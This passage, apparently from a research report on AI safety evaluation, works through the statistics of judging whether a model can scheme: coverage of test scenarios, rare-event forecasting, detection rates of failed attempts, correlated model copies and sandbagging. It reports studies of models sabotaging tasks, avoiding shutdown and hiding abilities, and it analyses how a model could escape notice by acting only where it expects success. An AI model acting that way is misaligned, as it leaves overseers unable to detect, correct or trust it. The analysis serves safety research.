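Deployment can also add monitors or take away permissions that the model had in the test, and then the tests overstate what the system can do. But companies add tools and memory to make a model more useful, so over time the tests are more likely to understate its abilities. Developers may overlook this gap because the task itself has not changed, and the usual statistics do not correct for it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that every task begins in a fresh session, and they warn that memory and tool use break this assumption by making the outcome of one task depend on earlier ones.

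### Estimating the share of use that is still unseen

A developer with a usage log can estimate how often deployment will produce a kind of context that the log does not contain. Suppose it samples 1,000 sessions, sorts them into kinds, and finds 60 kinds that appear exactly once. Now take away any one session and ask whether its kind appears among the other 999. The answer is no for the 60 sessions that are the only ones of their kind, and yes for all the rest. If each session in turn had been the newest, 6% of them would have been of a new kind. This is the Good–Turing estimate:

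chance that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / sample size.

At 10,000 sessions a day, about 600 would be of a kind missing from the sample. Even if the developer had built a scenario for every kind in the sample, and the model's success rate in those kinds were at most 0.5%, its overall success rate could be as high as 0.94 × 0.5% + 6%, or about 6.5%.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes the same estimate for deciding when to release software. Here the kinds are defects and the sample is users' reports. The paper calls the estimate an upper bound because it is slightly too high on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true probability averaged 27.7%. With 100 reports, the averages were 0.63%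 and 0.59%. But the estimate from a single sample can be too low. This happened about 47% of the time with 25 reports, so a developer that wants a limit with a stated level of confidence has to add a margin.

The estimate also depends on how finely the developer sorts the sessions. If the developer used only three broad kinds, such as coding, research and everything else, probably none would appear exactly once, so the estimate would be zero. *More Agents, More Reliable?* recommends defining each kind so that all its inputs are about equally difficult. For scheming, a kind that mixes monitored and unmonitored sessions would be too broad.

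Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that their method needs no operational profile. Reports from real users are already a sample of real use, but the estimate fails when the sample comes from somewhere else. Suppose the company in the example gives the model access to email, and email soon makes up 10% of its sessions. The old log still gives an estimate of 6%, although the true share of unseen kinds is now about 0.9 × 6% + 10%, or 15.4%. The developer could not have predicted this change from the log. A new model can cause a similar shift, because people give a more capable model work they would not have given the old one.

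The same number means something different when software generates the sample. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies the estimate to programs that generate test inputs automatically. If such a program has found no error, the estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that its next input will expose one. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas note that this chance depends on how the program generates inputs, and that users may behave quite differently.

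### How much results change with the context

These gaps would matter little if a model did about equally well in every context. Several groups have recently measured how much a model's results change when the task stays the same but the conditions around it differ.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* reports on agents that operate a computer. For each task, the researchers compared two sets of three runs. One set used an unchanged environment, and the other included two runs in environments with cosmetic differences. The researchers counted how often an agent succeeded on all three runs in a set.

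OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) concerns a set of puzzle games whose rules players must discover for themselves. The official test software discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history became long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long histories, as it does in its own products. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later made a similar comparison in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It compared software that lets the model keep notes of its own choosing with software that also preserves its hidden reasoning and summarises long histories.

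Of these experiments, only the one in *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) measured scheming. It tested five models in 400 scenarios, varying the conditions one at a time, including how much strategic guidance the prompt contained.

| What changed | Model | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic details of the environment | Claude | 61.2% | 55.7% | *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* |
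| Cosmetic details of the environment | GPT-5 | 45.4% | 41.6% | *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* |
| Memory settings | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| Memory settings, low reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 17.5% | 98.0% | ARC Prize |
| Light hint replaced by detailed guidance | o1 | 70.9% | 98.0% | Ruan and colleagues |
| Light hint replaced by detailed guidance | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.1% | 68.7% | Ruan and colleagues |

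The ARC-AGI-3 figures compare the number of actions a model needs with the number people need, so they are not success rates. OpenAI also had an interest in showing that its model was better than its official score, but ARC Prize had no such stake in Astra and found a large effect too. Even Astra's best score rose from 62.7% with one kind of software to 99.9% with the other.

Cosmetic changes had small effects in these tests, and GPT-5's drop was not statistically significant. The largest changes came from memory and from information in the prompt, and a deployed model might have both. Six comparisons from three unrelated tests cannot establish a general rule, and cosmetic changes can sometimes have large effects. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning.

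The scheming rates are less certain than the table suggests. Ruan and colleagues used a language model to decide which runs counted as scheming, and compared its decisions with human labels. Its accuracy and precision were both 83.03%, and it missed no case of scheming. These results are possible together only if it flagged every run in the comparison, so the check does not show whether it can recognise a harmless run.

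In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured robustness more systematically, testing 15 models on two benchmarks. They rephrased the instructions, changed details of the environment such as the order of data fields, or made tools fail. They then divided each model's accuracy under the new conditions by its original accuracy. Over two years of model releases, accuracy improved much more than overall reliability, which combines robustness with consistency and predictability.

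Rabanser and colleagues' robustness score divides a model's accuracy after a rephrasing by its accuracy before, and caps the ratio at 1. The cap suits a product whose buyers worry about losing performance, but it is a flaw when the score is used as evidence that a model lacks an ability. A model whose accuracy doubles after a rephrasing gets the same perfect score as one whose accuracy stays the same, and for a dangerous capability the doubling would be the more important result. The ratio also compares only average accuracy, so it is still 1 if a rephrasing makes the model succeed at ten tasks it had failed and fail at ten it had passed.

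### Gram and other generated scenarios

Writing scenarios by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly have language models generate them. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, May 2026) presents Google DeepMind's system for testing whether AI agents sabotage the work people give them. The system starts from 17 short descriptions, called seed scenarios. A language model called the auditor turns each seed into a simulated workplace and plays out the events while the tested model works in it.

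*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Google DeepMind's account of the work, describes two groups of seeds. In one, a misaligned model would have a reason to protect itself or gain power. In the other, sabotage would help with a legitimate goal but go against what the user evidently wanted. The auditor either simulates the setting and watches, or tries to provoke misbehaviour.

Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3% of the simulations, and in up to 8% when the auditor tried to provoke them. Lindner and colleagues attribute many of these cases to overeagerness, in which the models played along with scenarios that seemed fictional or pursued a goal so hard that they ignored unstated limits. To find the causes, a second system rebuilt individual cases as fixed environments and removed one element at a time. In one case, a model summarised a budget that recommended replacing it.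 When the system removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights, the rate of sabotage fell from 6.2% to 0.2%. More realistic environments and fewer nudges generally brought rates of misbehaviour close to zero.

Gram measures propensity to scheme, so low rates do not support the verdict that a model cannot scheme. In Google DeepMind's honeypot tests, which use the company's real internal code, the models did not scheme in any run without added prompts. When the company added prompts encouraging situational awareness or goal pursuit, but gave the model no hidden goal, 2 of 10 versions led to scheming, and only in Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Adding a hidden goal as well could bring out sophisticated scheming. This is evidence of some capability, but it does not show that the model could escape notice in practice.

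Gram's auditor can produce thousands of different conversations, but they all start from 17 seed ideas. If results from the same seed had a correlation of 0.5, any number of conversations from those 17 seeds would provide no more information than 34 independent runs. When a reader asked whether recognising a test made the models safer on balance, one of the authors replied that any overall figure would depend heavily on the choice of seeds.

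Ruan and colleagues generated far more variety. They combined 1,334 software tools from 28 domains with several types of goal and misbehaviour, and used three language models to write the scenarios. They had four models attempt each scenario and kept only those in which at least one model appeared to scheme. This is sensible for a stress test, since every remaining scenario offers a real opportunity to scheme. But the proportions in the suite do not reflect real use, and the suite leaves out scenarios in which none of the four models appeared to scheme but a stronger one might. People who rated a sample for realism gave the workplaces 3.8 out of 4 for plausibility but gave the tasks only 2.7 for solvability, so a model may fail some scenarios because the task cannot be solved.

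Generating more scenarios does not by itself close these gaps. A Good–Turing estimate near zero on generated scenarios means that the generator has started to repeat itself. A developer can learn more by taking a random sample of real sessions and counting how many fit none of the kinds of scenario in the suite. If 30 out of 1,000 fit none, u is about 3%, however many scenarios the generator wrote.

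### The argument from easier tests

A developer can defend a narrow suite without knowing the operational profile. It can make the tests deliberately favourable by giving the model the relevant information, good tools, plenty of time and weak oversight. If the model still fails, it should also fail in deployment, where conditions are harder. Stated exactly, the argument requires that for every deployment context c there is a tested context e with

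p(c) ≤ p(e).

If each situation in deployment is at least as hard for the model as some test, and p(e) is below the threshold t in every tested context, then p(c) is below t in every deployment context. This holds even if the suite is small and unlike normal use.

This condition can fail when the test is less favourable to the model than the testers believe. The official ARC-AGI-3 software gave every model the same simple interface. That interface put GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage, because OpenAI's own products let the model remember its reasoning. A developer that treated the official score as the model's upper limit would have set that limit at about a third of what the model achieved with its usual settings.

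Another is that difficulty for the model may not follow the order that people expect. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem. Yet even with the better memory settings, the model scored 38.3% on the puzzle games, below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester. Its failure to master simple puzzles did not mean that it could not do research mathematics. Giving a model more resources does not always help either. Under ARC Prize's standard software, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning and 17.5% with a little.

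Ruan and colleagues found signs that oversight can raise the scheming rate, even though it should make scheming harder. When the prompt said that someone was monitoring the model's actions but not its reasoning, the rate rose from 70.9% to 76.5% for o1, and by about five points each for o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Any one of these rises could be chance, but all three go in the same direction. They may also reflect willingness more than ability, since the scenarios do not fully separate the two. Still, a developer could not assume from these data that a test without oversight gives the highest rate.

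Testers can check the order of difficulty by looking for reversals, in which a model succeeds in the supposedly harder context and fails in the easier one. They need models that sometimes succeed, so they would have to use stronger models or give models extra help. If they found no reversals in forty independent pairs of contexts, the calculation used for repeated failures would limit the share of reversals to about 7%. But the pairs would have to represent the contexts in deployment, which raises the coverage problem again.

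Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a similar check for safe tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. Before relying on a substitute task, researchers should show that it predicts performance on other, similar tasks. The paper gives an R² of 0.25 as an example threshold, meaning the substitute accounts for a quarter of the variation in the other tasks' results. That may be enough to estimate a typical effect, but it is far too little to rule out success in any harder context.

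A test is most reliably easier than the real task when it is a necessary step of that task. If every harmful scheme in a deployment requires the model to alter a certain record unnoticed, its chance of completing a scheme cannot exceed its chance of altering that record. A developer could then test that step alone, under the conditions most favourable to the model, and an upper bound of 3% on the step would also apply to the whole scheme. The developer would have to show that every harmful scheme requires the step, and that nothing else in the deployed system, such as a script or a second model, can do it for the model.

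## When does success in a small share of situations matter?

Suppose a model can scheme successfully in only one kind of situation, which arises once in 100,000 tasks. Testers who sample ordinary tasks will probably miss it, but a widely used model will meet it every day. The number of successes to expect is

expected successes = tasks × share of enabling contexts × attempt rate × success rate

An enabling context is one where the model has a real chance of success. The attempt rate is the share of those contexts where the model tries, and the success rate is the share of its attempts that succeed.

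Take an invented model that does 10 million tasks a day. That is a modest number, since *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* puts the use of deployed language models at billions of queries a day. One task in 100,000 is an enabling context, the model tries every time, and 10% of its attempts succeed:

10,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 1 × 0.1 = 10 successes a day

Only one task in a million ends in a success. If testers sampled 1,000 of these tasks at random, they would have a 1% chance of including any enabling context. By the rule of three, 3,000 sampled tasks without a success would still be consistent with up to 10,000 successes a day. To expect less than one success a year, the developer would need a rate below about one in 3.65 billion. That is lower than the failure rates that aviation engineers already cannot demonstrate by testing. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman,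 Gillman and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that events almost impossible to observe in testing happen regularly once the public uses a model.

A verdict that a model cannot scheme is supposed to hold whatever the model's goals, so it cannot depend on the model rarely trying. But a model that tries at every opportunity is not the worst case, because each failed attempt gives overseers a chance to notice.

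### Failed attempts as a warning

The invented model fails 90 times a day. If overseers have a 5% chance of noticing each failure, independently of the others, they have about a 99% chance of noticing at least one within a day (1 − 0.95^90).

That may be too late if one success does serious harm. Each attempt ends in a success, a noticed failure or an unnoticed failure. Let s be the success rate and d the chance that overseers notice a failure, and assume that they do not notice successes. An unnoticed failure leaves everything as it was, so the chance that a success comes before the first noticed failure is

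s / (s + (1 − s) × d)

With s = 10% and d = 5%, this is 0.1/0.145, or 69%.

| Chance that overseers notice a failure | All 90 failures in a day pass unnoticed | A success comes before the first noticed failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 92% |
| 5% | 1% | 69% |
| 20% | practically 0% | 36% |
| 100% | 0% | 10% |

Even if overseers notice every failure at once, the last column cannot fall below 10%, because the first attempt has a 10% chance of success. The column also stays the same if the model tries less often. A model that acts in one enabling context out of a thousand will average one success every 100 days instead of ten a day, but the first noticed failure will also come a thousand times later.

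Failed attempts therefore protect well against harms that need many successes but poorly against harms that need only one. But if overseers treat a noticed failure as an isolated error and let the model carry on, it will keep succeeding at the same rate.

### When the model can tell where it would succeed

If the model can tell in advance which ten of its 100 daily opportunities would succeed, and acts only on those, it still succeeds ten times a day. But it never fails, so overseers have no failures to notice. A test that assigns the model a goal and counts successes would still give 10%. Testers therefore have to measure the accuracy of the model's self-assessment as a separate capability.

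Self-assessment helps a model only if its chance of success depends on the context. A model that always succeeds in ten of 100 contexts and never in the other 90 can gain a great deal by predicting which ten those are. A model with a 10% chance in all 100 gains nothing from self-assessment, because no context offers it better odds than another.

Researchers often measure this kind of judgement with AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher estimate of success to a random task at which it would succeed than to a random task at which it would fail. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table is based on the assumptions that the model's estimates follow two bell curves of equal width, one for successes and one for failures, and that the model acts only when its estimate is above a cutoff set to catch half of the ten possible successes.

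| Self-assessment | Successes a day | Failures a day | All failures pass unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing (0.5) | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| Weak (0.64) | 5 | 28 | 25% |
| Strong (0.95) | 5 | 0.9 | 96% |

These figures assume that the model can recognise the 100 enabling contexts among 10 million tasks. If it mistakes one ordinary task in 100,000 for an opportunity, it makes about 100 more attempts a day, all of which fail, and the chance that they all go unnoticed is 0.6%. A good AUROC on a balanced set of tests would not show that a model can avoid such mistakes, so testers would also need to know how often it wrongly expects success in ordinary work.

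Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, connect this kind of self-knowledge to a model's ability to acquire resources and to escape control. Their later paper, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), measured it by asking models from three families to estimate their chance of success before each of 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would not. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family.

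In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. The model gained $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure, and the researchers chose tasks so that it could solve half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its losses to decline about half the contracts and earned more, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. All the models chose roughly rationally given their own estimates of their chance of success, and their losses came mostly from estimates that were too high.

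Later agents have the same weakness. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 harder programming tasks. When reviewing finished solutions, Gemini 3 Pro predicted success 77% of the time, but the true rate was 22%. The corresponding figures were 73% and 35% for GPT-5.2 Codex, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared small and large models on computer-terminal tasks and found gaps of 13 to 41 percentage points between predicted and actual success.

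Overconfidence is the easier of the two problems for a model to overcome. If its estimates are always 40 points too high, it can act only on the highest ones, and Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious in roughly this way. Kaddour and colleagues corrected GPT-5.2 Codex's overconfidence almost completely with a simple statistical adjustment, but that kind of adjustment can't make a model better at telling its successes from its failures. Before starting work, the three models had AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.64, so the best of them matches the "weak" row of the table.

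A model could also limit its failures by abandoning attempts that go badly. In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% to 17% between a quarter and three quarters of the way through a task, but the drop was similar for tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. Barkan and colleagues found that most of the OpenAI models they tested became somewhat better at predicting success as they worked, while Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident.

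On this evidence, models of late 2025 and early 2026 would have made many failed attempts. However, the researchers tested models on programming, and a model may judge its chances differently when it tries to avoid notice. Barkan and colleagues think that current overconfidence limits several risks, but warn that calibration could improve quickly. They suggest asking models for the same advance estimates in tests where they try to get past a monitor.

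### Forecasting a rare behaviour from a small test

Testers may be able to predict how dangerous the most dangerous queries will be even if a test is too small to include them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, make such predictions using the elicitation probability, the chance that one query produces a given behaviour. This is the per-context success rate for a single query, and it is small but not zero for many queries.

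The forecast works as follows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p for each query in the test set.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate S, the share of all queries that would score higher.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores.
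5. To forecast the highest score among n queries, set S to 1/n. The line then gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.
6. Convert the score back to a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line is expected because of extreme value theory, the statistics of extreme events such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values follows one of three known distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is straight on this scale.

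Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. Going from one in 100 to one in 1,000 multiplies the natural logarithm by 0.75, from −9.2 to −6.9. If the pattern continues, the highest probability will be about 0.6% among 10,000 queries, 2% among 100,000 and 5% among a million.

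From this tail, Jones and colleagues calculate three measures of risk. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries above a chosen threshold, much like the share of enabling contexts. The aggregate risk is the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once if the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

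The total risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two groups of behaviours. In one, a language model wrote queries asking for dangerous chemical or biological information. In the other, a model given one of 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. They compared their forecasts with those of a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table gives the average error as a factor, so 10 means the forecast was typically ten times too high or too low.

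| Forecast | Extreme-value line | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information, worst-query risk | 50 | 250 |
| Dangerous information, behaviour frequency | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Dangerous information, aggregate risk | 20 | 300 |
| Misaligned choices, worst-query risk | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choices, behaviour frequency | 11 | 13,000 |

A factor of 50 is large, but most of the probabilities in that row were tiny, and the average error was below two percentage points. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous information were within a factor of ten. Across all settings, the line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the bell curve did so 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer too confident.

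The deployments in these experiments were at most about 1,000 times larger than the tests. The invented model does 10 million tasks a day, which is 10,000 times the size of a 1,000-query test, and over a year the ratio is 3.65 million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far but have not checked, because checking would require millions to billions of queries.

### Where the straight line can break

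The method cannot extrapolate if a model fails every run of every scenario, because all the estimated probabilities are then zero and there is no line to fit. Researchers can calculate the probability of a specific short answer directly from the model, even if the answer is too rare to appear in any run. A scheme that unfolds over hundreds of actions has no single answer whose probability they could calculate this way, so testers would need many more runs or a measure of how close each run came to success.

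The test queries must also come from the same distribution as the deployment queries, and must include the kinds that produce the highest risk. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these prompts, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. The ten highest test scores would then all come from other prompts, so the forecast could be far too low. Enabling contexts for scheming may well be missing from a test in the same way.

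Schwarzer and Niekum distinguish two other sources of error. Random variation in the highest test scores affects every model in the same way and usually makes the forecast too high. Curvature in the tail can make it too high or too low. They then tried the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven language models.

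They change the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a set of tasks into a small "test" and a large "deployment", and train the model so that its test scores predict its deployment scores. This reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 60 in a game where a model must not reveal a password, and by a factor of 14 in a simple navigation task. In a version without safeguards, training improved the forecast partly by making the model worse, and the highest chance of revealing the password rose from 11% to over 50%. The main version blocks changes that would raise a risk score. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model trained against any risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, which would be a serious drawback in a test for scheming.

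Strategic behaviour is harder to extrapolate than random variation. Jones and colleagues treat each query's elicitation probability as fixed and each deployment query as a random draw. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test has two sets of probabilities, and the line would fit only the harmless set. A model that acts only when several conditions hold together might have a probability of zero in almost all contexts and a high probability in a few, with no gradual rise to extrapolate. During long tasks, a model's earlier actions would also affect which contexts it meets later, so those contexts would not be random draws. Jones and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with human adversaries, who may adapt their queries to the model, but they test only adversaries who do not.

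OpenAI has tried a more direct method, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves. After release, they check this forecast by making the same count on real traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast was 21 times too low. GPT-5.4 used the web browser as a calculator, while appearing to search, in 35.2 of every 100,000 conversations, and the forecast was 1.7.

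This method reduces one of the strategic problems because its conversations resemble real use. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, classified at least 98.9% of ordinary test runs as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Williams and colleagues found that their simulated conversations were close to the real ones. But direct counting cannot reliably detect very rare events. The researchers expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about one conversation in 33,000, which is three times as often as the invented model's attempts. They note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

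Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare events with fewer samples by breaking one small probability into several larger ones. They take the most severe responses to a random set of prompts, for example the top tenth, generate more prompts like the ones that produced them, and repeat. If each of three rounds keeps a tenth of the responses, and a fifth of the final set crosses the danger line, the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02%. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long responses. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution, so they caution against reading the results as rates in real use. The method also needs a severity score that rises gradually towards the event, as the length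 of a response does.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also used forecasting. It estimated the probability of a harmful response for 30% of a set of 7,725 queries and reliably predicted the worst-query risk for the rest. The set consisted of 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, so if versions of the same query were in both parts, forecasting was easier than it would be in deployment. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes forecasting as suited to predicting when rare failures will emerge at scale, and offers a method for measuring one particular event precisely. None of these studies measured whether a model could scheme successfully, so a verdict that a model cannot scheme would need evidence that any method it took from them also works for scheming.

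### One success, many successes or an unbroken run

How many times a model must succeed to cause a harm can matter more than how many times it is expected to succeed. *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers*, from Redwood Research, which works on controlling untrusted AI, distinguishes concentrated from diffuse risks. A model that rarely sees an opportunity can still cause concentrated harm, for example by starting an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company at an unpredictable time. Diffuse harm, such as gradually sabotaging safety research, requires more frequent attempts, though the penalty for each may be smaller.

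We can compare two hypothetical models with the same expected number of successes a day. One schemes rarely but coherently, and the other often but incoherently. We again assume that overseers notice failures but not successes.

| | Rare and coherent | Frequent and incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a day | 1 | 90 |
| Success rate | 90% | 1% |
| Expected successes a day | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One success before a noticed failure, if overseers notice 5% of failures | 99% | 17% |
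| Ten successes before a noticed failure, if overseers notice 5% | 95% | less than 1 in 50 million |
| Ten successes before a noticed failure, if overseers notice 0.1% | 99.9% | 39% |
| Ten successes in ten attempts | 35% | practically 0% |

If one success is enough to cause the harm, the coherent model is much more dangerous, but the incoherent model's 17% chance of causing it is still worrying. A developer that dismisses clumsy scheming because it usually fails is relying on overseers to notice a failed attempt before another succeeds by luck.

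The incoherent model can't realistically succeed ten times if overseers notice 5% of its failures, but it quite possibly can if they notice only 0.1%. This makes diffuse harm difficult to guard against, because a failed attempt to spoil a research result may look like an ordinary mistake, which overseers might correct without suspecting anything.

The coherent model's advantage in causing diffuse harm also depends on frequent opportunities. With one attempt a month instead of one a day, it would need about eleven months to succeed ten times. A developer might replace the model before then. Google DeepMind, for example, released Gemini 3.1 Pro three months after Gemini 3 Pro.

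Some plans require success every time, so one failure ends the attempt even if nobody notices it. For these plans, pass^k is the right measure, and only the coherent model has a realistic chance of success.

If a harm needs only one success, testers should report the highest success rate in any context and estimate how often that context occurs. If a harm needs many successes spread over ordinary work, the average rate matters more, and a high rate in one very rare context adds little to the risk. Each of Google DeepMind's three routes to severe harm (sabotage of code, research and people's decisions) could take either form. For example, one change to a critical program might be enough, while misleading a whole line of research would probably take many separate acts.

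### Copies of one model

A company that deploys a model widely runs many copies of the same trained network, and these copies tend to succeed and fail together when given similar contexts. This changes how successes are distributed but not the expected number. In the example of 100 daily attempts with a 10% success rate, each attempt could have an independent 10% chance of success. Alternatively, all the copies could use the same approach, with a 10% chance that every attempt succeeds that day and a 90% chance that every attempt fails.

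| | Separate chances | All succeed or all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one | over 99.99% | 10% |
| Chance of 50 or more | practically 0% | 10% |

If all copies succeed or fail together, a developer that assumes they are independent will overestimate the chance of a harm that needs one success and greatly underestimate the chance of a harm that needs 50 successes on the same day. Real copies probably fall between full independence and identical outcomes, since they share a network but work with different instructions, tools and users.

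Copies also make the same errors when they assess themselves. Kaddour and colleagues provide indirect evidence of how strong this effect could be. They tested three models from different companies, which gave the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks before starting work. Only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Part of the agreement reflects overconfidence, because models that nearly always expect success will nearly always agree. When the models reviewed finished solutions for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct. Copies of one model would probably agree more often than these three models did.

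If copies can communicate, one copy's result can also change what the others do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had coordinated.

The monitoring system may also miss many failures for the same reason. The chance that all 90 failures pass unnoticed is 1% only if each has an independent 5% chance of being noticed. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the system cannot recognise this kind of scheming, and that otherwise it notices 10% of failures. The average is still 5%, but the chance that all 90 pass unnoticed rises to about 50%. This is a particular concern if the monitor is another copy of the same model, because it may overlook the same things.

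Identical copies help the developer in one respect, because a noticed failure by one copy is evidence about all of them, and the developer can restrict or retrain them all together.

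## What if the model can do more than its test results show?

A success shows that a model can scheme in at least one context, but a failure doesn't show that it can't, because it might succeed under conditions the testers didn't create. A model's best result is therefore a lower bound on its ability. A success can also mislead, for instance when the model exploits a flaw in the test. Testers can find such a flaw by studying the run, but they can't study an ability that never appeared.

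*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well across representative inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself, would get it to do so. For example, a reasonable prompt could tell a model to translate like a professional but couldn't give it a French–English dictionary. If such a prompt exists and the developer doesn't know it, the capability is hidden from them. Nobody can try every prompt, so it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability.

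### Why a capable model might fail every scenario

Weak elicitation is the most ordinary reason a model's test results understate its ability. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Testers whose prompts gave the same impression would underestimate such a model, even though it was not hiding its ability.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, doesn't have to start with a plan by the model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer could cause hidden underperformance by accident, through a shallow attempt to train dangerous knowledge out of a model, or on purpose, to get a model past its safety tests.

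A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Recognition makes sandbagging easier, but it can have other effects. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that a model might use its knowledge of the test to cheat and so look more capable than it is. It might also misbehave because it believes that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

All three causes differ from sampling error. If a model fails by bad luck, more runs will probably reveal its ability. But if testers use the same poor prompt throughout a suite, or the model recognises every scenario as a test, it will keep failing for the same reason.

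### A limit that more scenarios cannot lower

Suppose a developer starts with a 30% probability that a model is capable of scheming. If it is capable, there is a 10% chance that some common cause suppresses every success. Otherwise, a capable model succeeds in each scenario with probability one half, independently of the others. A model that is not capable always fails. After n failed scenarios, the probability that the model is capable is

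0.3 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^n) / (0.3 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^n) + 0.7)

| Scenarios failed | Probability of capability, no common cause | Probability of capability, 10% chance of a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.6% | 19.1% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 4.1% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 4.1% |

As n grows, 0.5^n goes to zero and the formula approaches 0.03/0.73, or 4.1%. A capable model with suppressed abilities fails every test, as an incapable model does, so we can't tell them apart however many failures we observe. This is an extreme case of the correlation between runs that reduces the effective number of runs.

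The failures can multiply the odds in favour of inability by at most 1/0.1, or 10. After about ten scenarios, the developer can make much more progress only by reducing the chance that the failures share a common cause. If that chance falls from 10% to 1%, the limit falls from 4.1% to 0.4%. If the chance is actually 50%, the limit is about 18%.

Both starting figures are invented, and no experiment has measured the second one for scheming. But researchers have tested how often elicitation recovers an ability they know a model is hiding.

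### Recovering abilities that researchers hid on purpose

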